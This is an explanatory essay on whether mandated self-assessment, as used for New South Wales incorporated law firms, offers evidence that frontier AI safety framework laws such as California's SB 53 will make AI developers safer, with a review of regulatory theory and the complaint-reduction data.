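# Can Self-Assessment Make AI Developers Safer? The Evidence from Law Firm Regulation

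## Management-based regulation and the argument from law firms to AI developers

Management-based regulation requires firms to analyse their own risks, write a plan to control them and carry it out, without dictating what the plan contains. Governments have applied it to meat packing, chemical plants, mines and railways. It reached law firms in Australia in the early 2000s, and since 2025 several laws have imposed something similar on the companies that build the most capable AI. By its main measure, the law firm experiment was strikingly successful. Whether that success is a reason to expect the AI laws to work depends on several further claims, any of which could be wrong.

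Lawyers traditionally answer to their regulator as individuals, and usually only after somebody complains. In 2001 the Australian state of New South Wales let law firms organise themselves as ordinary companies, with no restriction on who could own the shares. Many people feared that outside investors would put commercial pressure on lawyers' ethics. The state therefore required these firms, called incorporated legal practices, to maintain "appropriate management systems" for keeping their lawyers within their professional duties. The regulator put this vague requirement into practice through self-assessment, in which each firm reviewed and rated its own systems and reported the result. *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management* (Parker, Gordon and Mark 2010) found that complaints to the regulator about lawyers, whether upheld or not, fell by about two-thirds afterwards.

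The AI case is newer and has no such figure. It concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until recently, their handling of severe risks in the United States rested on voluntary promises. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires the larger ones to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. New York enacted its own statute, the RAISE Act, that December and aligned it with California's the following March, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. In the European Union, developers can meet their duties under the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires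 such a framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains.

### Planning, acting and results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) introduced the name "management-based regulation", though other scholars had already described much the same thing as "enforced self-regulation". *Management-Based Regulation* divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and classifies a rule by the stage at which the government intervenes. A building code that requires a particular kind of fire door applies at the acting stage, since it prescribes the means. A limit on a factory's chimney emissions applies at the output stage, and the factory can meet it however it likes. A requirement to have a food safety plan applies at the planning stage, since the firm must think through its own problem and then act on what it finds.

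The 1996 American rules for meat and poultry, known as HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), show what this involves. A processor first draws a flow chart of each step the food goes through in the plant and works out what could go wrong at each one. It then picks the steps, such as cooking, where it can remove a hazard or cut it to an acceptable level. For each of these, the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do if a reading falls outside the limit. When that happens, the plant must find the cause, prevent a repeat and keep the affected product off the market. The plant chooses the hazards, limits and procedures itself, but it must keep records of all this, which government inspectors may read.

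Disclosure duties are harder to tell apart from management-based regulation. A calorie-labelling rule requires a firm to gather and publish information, and gathering information is also the first step of any plan. Coglianese and Lazer classify these rules by their purpose. If lawmakers want to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal. If they want managers to notice their own firm's effects and change its behaviour, the rule is an "elementary" form of management-based regulation. The full form also requires plans and procedures based on the information.

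SB 53 is close to this line. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) treats it as "disclosure-centered regulation", and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly notes that it prescribes no specific standards and has developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Yet a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, whereas a pure disclosure rule would not penalize the developer for this.

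Voluntary schemes differ in that companies can choose whether to take part. For example, many companies have joined the European Commission's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, which offers guidelines for managing their environmental effects. They do much the same planning that a mandatory scheme would require, but they can leave if they lose interest.

In practice, governments mix these instruments. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, set limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* alongside its HACCP rules. So the term "management-based" only partly describes what a regime requires.

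### Five questions about any regime

Five questions bring most of the differences out. They follow, more or less, the design choices that Coglianese and Lazer discuss.

1. Who sets the goals?
2. Who writes the plan?
3. Who approves the plan?
4. Who checks it?
5. What happens on failure?

Coglianese and Lazer's definition of management-based regulation covers regimes so different that success in one may not predict success in another. In American meat plants, the Department of Agriculture sets the goal and the plant writes the plan. The plan needs no advance approval, but inspectors are on site continuously, and a plant breaks the rules if its plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated food. In Massachusetts, the Toxics Use Reduction Act requires each firm that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less of them. A state-authorised planner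 must certify the plan, but it stays confidential and the firm has no duty to carry it out.

Loose and tight goals both have drawbacks. The Massachusetts regulations ask for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxics, which gives an inspector very little to enforce. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is easier to enforce because it lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. But if the agency keeps adding detail, it ends up prescribing means, and the firm loses the freedom that this kind of regulation was meant to give it.

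Whether a regulator approves plans in advance depends mostly on its resources. Canada approves fish processors' plans before they are used, while the United States, whose agency has less money, reviews them afterwards. Prior approval would cost too much where a rule covers tens of thousands of sites, as the American chemical safety rules do. That objection hardly applies to an industry of five to eight companies, though the regulator may still lack staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

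Regulators can check whether a firm follows its plan and whether the plan is any good, but they often manage only one of the two. Coglianese and Lazer report a 2002 American government audit which found that inspectors inside meat plants could check whether the plants followed their plans but lacked the expertise to judge the plans themselves. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it might take them up to five more years to review every plan in their area. To judge a plan, a regulator also needs an adequacy standard, meaning an outside minimum that the plan must meet. Without one, a company can comply perfectly with a poor plan. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the federal government examine both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate.

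Who employs the auditor also matters. Private auditors can stretch a regulator's budget, but if firms choose and pay them, they have a reason to be lenient with their clients. Independent assurance, in which a body that the company does not control checks its safety claims, is therefore stronger than an audit, which need not be independent.

### When management-based regulation makes sense

The alternatives to management-based regulation both demand knowledge that a regulator may not have. A regulator can prescribe means only if it knows what works, and if the same measures work for most firms and keep working for some years. It can prescribe results only if it can measure them at a tolerable cost. Coglianese and Lazer find the case for management-based regulation strongest where firms differ widely or change quickly, and the harm is also hard to measure. This argument assumes that a firm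 understands better than any official how its own operations cause harm, so the cheapest way to find a remedy is to make the firm look for it.

Food contamination fits well. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has left the plant. Chemical accidents fit for a different reason. They are so rare that a plant's clean record does not show whether it is safe or has been lucky.

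Law firms seem to fit the theory too. Clients often cannot judge the quality of legal work, and a routine that suits a firm of three hundred lawyers would not suit a firm of two. In 2011, Schneyer's *On Further Reflection* applied the theory to American law practice, arguing that the disciplinary system took shape when most lawyers worked alone and still reacts to complaints about individuals. In a modern firm, ethical conduct also depends on what Schneyer calls the "ethical infrastructure" of the workplace, roughly its management systems and culture. The article recommends a more proactive, management-based approach inspired by the Australian reforms.

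In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation of AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that oversight has to continue after release, because nobody can test a model before release with tools that do not yet exist. Both points seem right, but the variety here lies in the uses of the models and in the speed of change. There are very few frontier developers, so an official could get to know every one of them, while no food inspector could know every plant. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also finds the small number encouraging, since a handful of very rich companies can cope with the uncertainty that broad principles create.

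These arguments support preferring management-based regulation to the alternatives, but they don't yet show that it will achieve much. Coglianese and Lazer concede that a regulator who knows too little to write good rules will also find it hard to recognise good management. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash argue that such strategies can do some good, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the main way of protecting the environment.

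### Why a firm would plan, and why it would follow the plan

Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to work out what a regulator has to enforce. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs the firm more than it brings in. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, *E(M)*. Without regulation, it will plan if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and then carry out the plan if *M* is greater than zero. The regulator can add an expected penalty *P₁* for not planning and another, *P₂*, for planning but not carrying out the plan. The firm then plans if *E(M)* − *C* is greater than −*P₁*, and carries out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P₂*.

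Suppose a study of the firm's operations has a 10% chance of revealing a saving worth $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing. Then *E(M)* is $100,000, and the firm will pay for the study if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem whose solution helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. *E(M)* falls to $100,000 minus $200,000, or −$100,000, and the firm would rather not do the study. A regulator that only enforces how firms carry out their plans can therefore cause them to plan less.

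The model has an easy case and a hard case. In the easy case, the firm would not have studied the problem on its own, but once it does, the remedy pays for itself. The government then only needs to require the planning. Massachusetts relied on this when it regulated toxic chemicals, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had found, although they didn't have to. In the hard case, the remedy costs the firm more than it gains, so the government has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through, and it must be able to judge both. Coglianese and Lazer think the hard case is probably the most common.

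Law firms may have been an easy case. A firm that discovers it has been losing letters or ignoring clients has selfish reasons to stop. A frontier developer whose test results are a reason to hold back a new model would lose a great deal by delaying, while most of the benefit would go to other people. If so, the size of *P₂* matters much more for AI than it did for law. For companies with annual revenues above $500 million, *P₂* in California cannot exceed $1 million per violation, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives a figure of $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Fines of this size would not be enough on their own to make a company comply, though it might do so to protect its reputation or because its staff care about the risks.

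### How self-assessment could work, and how it could fail

A self-assessment might also change a firm in ways that don't depend on penalties. The most appealing possibility is that managers learn from it. They answer questions they had never asked, find that nobody tracks deadlines or conflicts of interest, and fix the problem. They may also take the resulting rules more seriously because they wrote them. If so, the benefit comes from doing the assessment itself, and it should be largest in firms that had never thought about the subject. A company that already employs a large team to study a risk would have less to gain.

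A regime can also make a named partner or director answerable for weaknesses in the firm's systems that were previously a shared responsibility. Schneyer's history of the American rules suggests that a written duty is not enough to achieve this. Since 1983 the American Bar Association's model rules have required law firm partners to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. Most states adopted the duty, but disciplinary bodies rarely enforce it, and Schneyer says that nobody knows what effect it has had.

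Another mechanism is fear of audit. A firm puts its systems in order because somebody may inspect them. This works through *P₁* and *P₂*, so it depends on a real chance that someone who can recognise a problem will visit. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government in such a regime as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately. Without that power, this mechanism would disappear, though learning might survive.

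The most worrying failure is ritual compliance, in which a firm completes the required paperwork without changing its behaviour. Parker and colleagues set out this possibility at the start of their study as the pessimistic reading of the New South Wales scheme: "appropriate management systems" would replace lawyers' professional judgement with box-ticking, and clients would be no better off. They link it to *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, a 1997 book by the accounting scholar Michael Power.

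Without lying, a firm can spend as little as possible on the analysis, choose the cheapest plan that will pass, and leave out any hazard that an inspector is unlikely to spot. Inspection may do little to stop this. When the US Food and Drug Administration began enforcing HACCP in fish processing, its inspectors came once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so they read the paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation relies on firms knowing their own hazards better than regulators do, but that the hazards only a firm can see are also the easiest for it to conceal.

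Writers on AI regulation have raised similar worries about the idea. *From Principles to Rules* points out that the gap between developers' interests and the public's could justify either detailed rules or broad principles, because companies might not be trustworthy interpreters of principles but might also game rules. Coglianese and Crum are enthusiastic about management-based regulation, but they say that without audits, firms will tend to produce purely formal plans.

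Ritual and real compliance can look the same on file, since both produce a completed form. Telling them apart requires a measure that the firm does not write itself, which makes the complaint figures from New South Wales useful. Parker and colleagues also found that a firm's rating of its own systems made no difference to its complaints. That could mean that the ratings were partly ritual while the exercise as a whole was not.

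### The argument, stated as premises

Nobody seems to have published an argument that applies the New South Wales results to the AI framework laws. Schneyer connects the theory of management-based regulation to law firms. Coglianese and Crum connect it to AI, but their evidence that it works comes from toxic air pollution and food safety. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) come closest. They propose governing AI creators, developers and operators through something like lawyers' codes of professional conduct. But those codes set out the duties of a profession's members, and the New South Wales reform added a duty on the firm because lawyers' individual duties seemed insufficient.

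Others look to different models altogether. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, borrows from financial regulation, where an industry writes binding rules under government oversight. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, would make companies buy regulatory services from private regulators that the government licenses. The argument assembled here therefore joins separate literatures, and none of these authors is committed to it:

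1. Mandated self-assessment caused complaints about New South Wales law firms to fall.
2. Fewer complaints meant less misconduct.
3. AI framework laws are the same kind of instrument as the New South Wales requirement.
4. The conditions that made the requirement work in law firms are present at AI developers.
5. So AI framework laws will make frontier developers safer.

All four premises are plausible, but they need different kinds of support. To show that self-assessment caused the fall in complaints, a before-and-after comparison is not enough, because something else may have changed at the same time. The step from complaints to misconduct requires evidence that complaints are a good measure of misconduct. Clients may complain less because a firm has become politer, without its lawyers otherwise changing their conduct. A complaint also differs from a misconduct finding, which is a formal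 decision that a lawyer broke professional standards.

Whether the AI laws are the same kind of instrument as the New South Wales scheme depends on the answers to the five questions, not on a shared label. The premise about conditions is the hardest to assess, because nobody can say whether the right conditions are present at AI developers without first knowing which mechanism made the scheme work in law firms. If it was learning, the effect on developers depends on how much they still have to learn from writing a framework; if it was fear of the regulator, the effect depends on who will inspect them.

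If a premise is false, the law firm evidence gives no reason to expect the AI laws to work. The laws might still be useful, and evidence from other fields, such as food safety, might support them.

The conclusion also does not specify what "safer" is being compared with. Even a weak duty to write a plan and follow it could be an improvement on voluntary promises. But a fall in complaints after self-assessment does not show whether such a duty would do better than a law with an adequacy standard and independent assurance.

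## How New South Wales made law firms assess themselves

The duty to maintain appropriate management systems was a condition attached to a larger change in who could own a law firm. For most of the twentieth century, Australian solicitors could practise only alone or in partnership with other solicitors. Defenders of this rule argued that it protected clients, because partners were liable without limit for one another's mistakes.

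Fortney and Gordon (2012), in *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive*, describe how New South Wales relaxed the rule in stages. In 1990 the state let solicitors form companies, but only solicitors and their relatives could hold shares, and liability stayed unlimited, so most solicitors saw no point in forming one. From 1994 lawyers could form partnerships with other professionals if the lawyers kept most of the votes and at least 51% of the income, but few did. A government review that began in 1998 found the remaining restrictions anti-competitive. In 1999 the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, agreed that anyone should be able to own shares in a law firm, subject to "adequate safeguards" for the integrity of legal practice.

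Parliament passed the new law in 2000, and it took effect on 1 July 2001, according to the Law Society of NSW's *Incorporated Legal Practice Toolkit* (2021). It added two safeguards. Each incorporated practice needed at least one "legal practitioner director", a director who was also a fully licensed lawyer. That director had to ensure that the firm set up and maintained appropriate management systems. The state's *Legal Profession Act 2004* kept this duty and required the systems to enable the firm to provide legal services "in accordance with the professional obligations of Australian legal practitioners". The systems also had to prevent non-lawyer colleagues from interfering with those obligations.

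The 2001 law did not define "appropriate management system", even though directors could lose their licences for not having one. Fortney and Gordon found that the speeches introducing the law in Parliament did not discuss the term either.

### The 2003 forum and the ten objectives

Steve Mark, the state's Legal Services Commissioner, was largely responsible for defining the phrase. The Commissioner's office handles complaints about lawyers and shares the regulation of incorporated practices with the Law Society. In 2003 Mark brought together 35 people for a three-day forum, from the Attorney General's Department, the Law Society, the lawyers' professional indemnity insurer, a legal training college and incorporated practices of various sizes.

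The participants debated whether the regulators should prescribe particular systems and monitor them, how to judge firms of very different sizes by one standard, and what each approach would cost. They chose guidelines because they thought no single set of systems could suit every firm and wanted standards the profession would embrace. Mark then proposed that firms assess themselves. In a later interview with Watson (2010), in *Been there, done that*, Mark said the office had asked firms "what they considered appropriate" and had agreed the objectives with the legal community.

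For the content, the forum started from a document that listed common areas of complaint against lawyers. It originally had fifteen entries. Over the following months, the commissioner's office and the other participants turned it into ten objectives:

1. **Negligence:** work competently.
2. **Communication:** keep clients informed, promptly and courteously.
3. **Delay:** deliver and follow up work on time.
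4. **Liens and file transfers:** resolve quickly any dispute over handing on a client's papers, which a lawyer may sometimes keep until the client pays.
5. **Costs:** explain charges, bill properly, and document the start and end of each engagement.
6. **Conflicts of interest:** identify and resolve them early.
7. **Records:** avoid losing or destroying documents.
8. **Undertakings:** keep formal promises and comply with orders from courts and regulators.
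9. **Supervision:** check the work of staff and hold the right licences.
10. **Trust accounts:** account properly for clients' money.

Fortney and Gordon call the areas "fairly rudimentary", which seems right, since a competent firm would have recognised every item. The origin of the list affects how to read the later results. The regulator built the scheme around the things clients complained about, so any effect it had was most likely to appear in complaints.

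### From the letter to the follow-up

When a firm incorporated, the Law Society notified the commissioner's office, which sent the firm's legal practitioner director a self-assessment form. For each objective, the form listed key concepts to consider and examples of how a firm might achieve it. The examples were only a guide, and directors decided for themselves whether a gap mattered in their practice and what to do about it.

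In the same letter, the office asked for the completed form within three months and offered help. It also reminded the director that the regulators could audit the firm.

The director rated the firm on the objectives and returned the form, which a member of the commissioner's staff reviewed. If the director had rated the firm "compliant" or "fully compliant", the office replied that the firm needed to do nothing more. Otherwise, the office sent written guidance, which might include a course guide from the training college, and asked the director to confirm in writing that the firm had fixed the problem or to report on its progress. It then monitored the response. Firms usually got extra time, unless the problem put the public at risk.

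The office first sent the form in 2004 to all 284 incorporated practices that existed then, and 276 returned it. Some directors welcomed the exercise, and one wrote that it "gave us some ideas for improvement". Another director complained about having to document things the firm was already doing.

Of the 620 firms whose forms Parker and colleagues later analysed, 62% rated themselves compliant on all ten objectives at the first attempt, as Fortney and Gordon report, and about half of the others became compliant within three months. For the firms that complied at the first attempt, the whole exchange could have consisted of a letter, a form and a reply. Firms rated themselves highest on trust accounting and lowest on communication and supervision.

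### Communication at an invented firm

Suppose that three solicitors in a Sydney suburb, who mostly handle house sales and divorces, have just incorporated. Their director has reached the second objective, communication. A later form from the neighbouring state of Victoria, the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Legal Practice Self-Assessment Audit* (2020), covers the same ten objectives and breaks this one into six points. The director might fill it in like this:

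| Point on the form | What the firm does now | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell clients in writing what steps their case involves | Has a leaflet for house sales but none for divorces | Write one for divorces |
| State in writing what the firm will and will not do | Does so in every costs agreement | None |
| Give a likely timescale and cost | Gives the cost only | Add a timescale |
| Tell the client who will work on the case | Names the solicitor, but a paralegal takes most of the calls | Name the paralegal too |
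| Agree how and when to communicate, and keep to it | Solicitors ring back when they can | Promise a reply within one working day |
| Deal with complaints promptly, through someone else where possible | The solicitor complained about replies | Pass complaints to another solicitor and keep a log |

Victoria's form has a scale from 1, for an objective the firm has not addressed, to 5, for systems the firm documents, regularly assesses and improves when necessary. This firm would probably get a 2, for a firm that has made a start but whose systems do not fully work. In New South Wales, the director would have reported that the firm was not compliant, and the commissioner's office would have sent guidance. A few weeks later, the director would have written back that the divorce leaflet was ready and that complaints now went to a different solicitor, and the office would have noted the reply.

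The director has learned from this, for example, that divorce clients get no written explanation of what will happen to them. The remedies are cheap, and most of them would probably save the firm trouble. But the director alone decided that one working day was a reasonable time to return a call, and nobody from the regulator came to check whether the solicitors returned calls that quickly. A lazy director could have called the firm compliant on the first day and received the letter saying no further action was necessary.

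### Audits and sanctions

The regulator could use audits to check on directors who filled in the form carelessly. The 2001 law allowed the commissioner and the Law Society to review whether an incorporated practice was complying with its duties, and the 2004 Act extended the audit power to all law practices. The commissioner's office selected firms by risk, based on their answers on the form, their history of complaints and how well they met other regulatory requirements. A firm that rated itself highly could therefore still be audited if clients kept complaining. Fortney and Gordon think the possibility of an audit may have discouraged directors from treating the form as a formality, though most firms would not have been audited.

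Both firms and individual directors faced severe sanctions. Under the 2004 Act, a director who failed to ensure that the firm had appropriate systems could be guilty of professional misconduct and could lose the practising certificate that every lawyer needs to work. Frances Moffitt of the Law Society of NSW cites a 2011 tribunal case as authority that a breach of this duty could amount to misconduct (*Principals: Why It's So Important to Set the Right Tone*, 2016). The director might also have to answer for misconduct by a lawyer the firm employed. If an audit satisfied the regulators that the firm had failed to put satisfactory management and supervision in place, they could ask the Supreme Court to ban it from providing legal services.

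The commissioner's office saw its work mainly as teaching, an approach it called "education towards compliance". It first responded to a bad self-assessment with advice. This probably made it easier for directors to be honest, since admitting to a weakness brought a course guide and some extra time rather than punishment.

### Who set the goals and who checked

The five questions about any management-based regime have fairly clear answers here. Parliament set a general goal, and the regulator turned it into ten objectives with the profession's help. Each firm designed its own systems, and nobody approved them in advance. The closest equivalent to approval was the regulator's reply to a firm that had rated itself compliant, which relied on the firm's own word. The firm's director did the first check, then the regulator read the self-assessment form and audited firms that looked risky. A firm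 that fell short got guidance first, and its director risked disciplinary action if the failures were serious enough.

The regulator controlled the objectives, so a firm could not leave conflicts of interest out of its assessment because they were awkward or because its lawyers thought them unimportant. The objectives were also backed by professional rules that lawyers had to obey anyway, such as those on disclosing costs and handling clients' money. An auditor could therefore ask whether a firm's systems were good enough for its lawyers to meet those rules, not just whether the firm had followed its own procedures. This was a kind of adequacy standard, though a loose one, because people could still disagree about what was "appropriate".

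The other strong feature was the sanction the regulator held in reserve, the loss of a director's practising certificate. For most directors the chance of this may have been tiny, but they would have lost their livelihood, so under Coglianese and Lazer's model the expected penalty could still have been large enough to affect what they did.

The checking was weaker. If a firm rated itself compliant and attracted no complaints, quite possibly nobody outside the firm ever looked at its systems.

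### Growth, and the end of the duty in New South Wales

Incorporation was popular. Watson reports that by August 2010 there were 934 incorporated practices, or 19% of the state's law practices. A later opinion piece from the commissioner's office, published in the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *The Oxford Project*, gives the number as over 1,200, or 30%, including firms that combined law with other services. Most were sole practitioners or had three to ten partners.

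The outside investors people had worried about were much rarer. In 2007, Slater & Gordon became the first law firm in the world to list on a stock exchange, and only one other Australian firm had followed by the time of that article. Firms had other reasons to incorporate, including limited liability and lower taxes. So a safeguard that lawmakers designed with commercial owners in mind applied mostly to small, fairly ordinary law firms.

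On 1 July 2015 the Legal Profession Uniform Law replaced the 2004 Act. Moffitt explains that no type of law practice now has a positive obligation to implement appropriate management systems. Instead, every principal of every firm, incorporated or not, must take reasonable steps to ensure that its lawyers comply with their professional obligations. The law does not define "reasonable steps". Moffitt suggests that principals should start by building management systems around the same ten objectives, but warns that the systems will achieve little if lawyers apply them only sometimes or "simply don't care". Moffitt does not suggest that lawmakers dropped the obligation to implement management systems because it had failed.

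The regulators kept some powers over firms' systems. They can audit any law practice, according to the Law Society of NSW, but only on reasonable grounds arising from a complaint or from the conduct of the practice or its people. After an audit or investigation, they can issue a "management system direction", which orders the firm to put appropriate systems in place and may require periodic reports on them. A tribunal can disqualify a firm that ignores such a direction.

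Self-assessment survives as part of this process. Mark's successor as commissioner wrote in the Law Society Journal that a firm's principals usually complete a questionnaire about the ten objectives before an audit. But a firm in New South Wales now gets the questionnaire once the commissioner has grounds to suspect a problem, whereas the old scheme made every newly incorporated firm assess its systems, even if it had done nothing wrong. The fall in complaints that Parker and colleagues found therefore occurred under a scheme that the state no longer runs.

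The Office of the NSW Legal Services Commissioner has scaled back even its remaining in-person compliance audits, because of the demands of handling complaints and because senior lawyers were covering a vacant post. Its *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) records 2,960 complaints, 118 more than the year before. The office planned to reconsider how to use audits and management system directions once it was fully staffed. Any regulator that handles complaints as well as audits faces this risk, since complaints keep arriving and an audit can usually wait.

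### Queensland and Victoria today

Queensland, which adopted a similar regime, still has the original duty. Its regulator, the Legal Services Commission, sends each new incorporated practice a self-assessment questionnaire about six months after the firm gives notice that it will start work. The questionnaire has shrunk from ten objectives to three: communication, costs and supervision. If the answers reveal a weakness, the commission sends a second questionnaire twelve months later to see what the firm has done about it.

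Full audits are rare there too. The Legal Services Commission's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) counts 1,964 incorporated practices, which make up about 68% of solicitors' firms in the state. It also counts eight open compliance audits, or roughly one for every 245 incorporated practices. The commission began four of the eight that year but made no further progress on them, because one key employee was on extended leave and the others had to help clear a backlog elsewhere.

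Victoria relies most on firms' goodwill. Its regulator, the Victorian Legal Services Board, can audit firms with obvious problems and order changes to their systems. It offers all other firms the ten-objective form for their own use, encourages them to be candid about where they fall short, and does not require them to send in the results.

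## Whether self-assessment caused the fall in complaints

The main evidence for self-assessment is research that Parker and colleagues carried out in 2008, using the regulator's complaint records and the self-assessment forms of 620 incorporated practices. Fortney and Gordon report that this research found that complaint rates fell by two-thirds after the first self-assessment, and that self-assessed practices drew complaints at one-third of the rate of firms that had never incorporated.

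Parker and colleagues describe their evaluation as "preliminary" and conclude that the scheme "may have made a substantial difference". They think the benefit came from what firms learned and changed while assessing themselves, regardless of their rating. For this to be right, firms must have changed something, and nothing else happening at the time can have been enough to cut complaints by as much. There is decent evidence that firms changed, but it is much harder to rule out other causes.

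### Evidence that firms changed their systems

In 2006 Seamus Miller and Matthew Ward, of an Australian research centre for applied philosophy and public ethics, examined 200 incorporated practices. They used the firms' forms, their complaint records and their letters to and from the regulator. Fortney and Gordon report that 63% of these practices had written substantial comments on the form and not just a rating. The letters indicated that 56% had changed their management systems because of the exercise. (The Office of the Legal Services Commissioner's *Annual Report 2005-06* gives 63% as the share that made changes. It came out before the final version of the research and may have mixed up the two figures.)

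A letter describing a new procedure is better evidence than a ticked box. But the firms were writing to a regulator that could discipline their directors, so a director who had admitted a weakness had a reason to report that the firm had dealt with it.

Fortney and Gordon's own survey, in 2012, avoided this problem by keeping the answers anonymous. They invited practices that had incorporated between the start of 2007 and the start of 2011 and had at least two solicitors. Of the 356 directors who received the questionnaire, 141 completed it, or just under 40%. The directors ticked the steps their firm had taken when it first assessed itself:

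| Step | Share of directors |
|---|---|
| Reviewed policies or procedures | 84% |
| Revised systems, policies or procedures | 71% |
| Adopted new ones | 47% |
| Strengthened firm management | 42% |
| Gave more attention to ethics initiatives | 29% |
| Trained staff more | 27% |
| Sought guidance from the regulator or someone else | 13% |
| Hired a consultant | 6% |

About 62% of the directors also agreed that the exercise had taught their firm how to improve its service to clients, and 15% disagreed. One director wrote that it "exposed a number of areas that required a policy update". Only 12% called it meaningless box-ticking.

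The directors who answered may have been unusually keen, since the invitation came from the commissioner and people who resented the form could decline to answer. If every director who did not finish the questionnaire had changed nothing, about 100 of the 356 firms, or 28%, revised their systems. The true share is probably between 28% and 71%, which is a lot of firms either way. But the survey left out sole practitioners, who made up a large share of incorporated practices and whose systems may be little more than their own habits.

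The survey also offers some evidence that the form shaped what firms did. Fortney and Gordon asked about specific procedures, some of which the form gave as examples. Nearly all the firms (99%) had policies on costs agreements, which the form mentions, while 83% had a standard procedure for taking on new clients, which it does not. Similarly, 92% regularly checked their lawyers' credentials, an example from the form, but only 66% had an uninvolved lawyer periodically review all current files. Fortney and Gordon suggest that firms used the form as a kind of "cookbook". That seems plausible, but the form's examples may have been procedures that most firms already followed.

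More awkwardly, the directors did not think their clients had become much happier. On a scale from 1 (no impact) to 3 (high impact), they rated the exercise's effect on firm management at 2.47 on average and on communication with clients at 2.13, but on client satisfaction at only 1.73. This low score could still fit with a two-thirds fall in complaints, because complaints to a regulator are rare, and a firm could prevent most of its worst disputes without the typical client noticing.

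### Incorporation or self-assessment

The firms had also become companies. That could reduce complaints on its own if, for instance, a firm used the change to drop a troublesome kind of work or to look for business clients, who tend to complain less. According to Fortney and Gordon, Parker and colleagues concluded from their statistical analyses that neither the changes that come with incorporation nor anything distinctive about these firms could explain the drop.

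The timing of the scheme makes it possible, at least for some firms, to separate the effect of self-assessment from the effects of incorporation and the legal duty that came with it. Firms could incorporate from July 2001, but the regulator did not send out self-assessment forms until 2004. The earliest incorporated practices therefore spent up to three years as companies, with a director answerable for appropriate management systems, before the regulator asked them to assess themselves. If incorporation or the legal duty had been enough to reduce complaints, the fall should have started in those years. A fall that began only after the form arrived would be much better evidence that self-assessment caused it.

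This only helps with the early firms. At most 276 of the 620 forms came from the first mailing, so at least 344 came later. Most of the later firms would have received the form soon after they incorporated. When incorporation and the form are only months apart, it is very hard to tell which had an effect.

Many of the later firms also had only a short history before they assessed themselves. In Fortney and Gordon's survey, only 55% of directors said that their firm had existed before it incorporated. When a new firm assesses itself after a few months, few clients have had time to become unhappy beforehand. This should make a fall in complaints harder to find, so it is not a reason to doubt the result, but it does mean that the evidence for a fall must come mostly from firms with a longer history.

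Even if complaints fell because of what happened after firms received the form, the questions on it may not be the only cause. The regulator's advice and audits may also have helped, though they can't have been very intensive. In 2006, two staff with no administrative support were responsible for 572 incorporated practices. The Office of the Legal Services Commissioner's *2007-08 Annual Report* lists five formal reviews of incorporated practices since January 2008, and some less formal ones. So few reviews could not have cut complaints by two-thirds across hundreds of firms.

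The fear of an audit might have had a larger effect. In the 2012 survey, 43% of directors agreed that the possibility of an audit made directors more candid when they filled in the form. Perhaps directors learned from the exercise partly because they were too nervous to rush it. If so, the same form would have achieved less without a regulator behind it.

### What a comparison group does to the estimate

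Complaints might have fallen at these firms even without self-assessment. Researchers usually allow for this by taking the change in complaints at these firms and subtracting the change over the same period at firms that did not assess themselves. The numbers below are invented and show complaints per 100 lawyers per year.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessed firms | 9 | 3 | −6 |
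| Other firms | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Estimated effect of self-assessment | | | −5 |

Complaints per 100 lawyers fell by 6 at the self-assessed firms, but they also fell by 1 at the other firms (second row), so the estimated effect of self-assessment should be 5. If complaints at the other firms had fallen from 9 to 5, the estimate would be only 2, even with the same two-thirds fall at the self-assessed firms.

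Economists call this method "difference in differences". It assumes that without the form, complaints against the self-assessed firms would have followed the same trend as complaints against the others.

Complaints across New South Wales did fall relative to the number of lawyers. The commissioner's office received 2,801 written complaints in its first year, when the state had about 12,000 lawyers, and 2,783 in 2005–06, when it had about 20,000. Complaints per 100 lawyers therefore fell from roughly 23 to 14, or by 40% in eleven years. At this pace, they would fall by about 17% in four years. If the typical "before" and "after" periods in the study were about four years apart, the general decline would explain only around a quarter of the fall that Parker and colleagues found.

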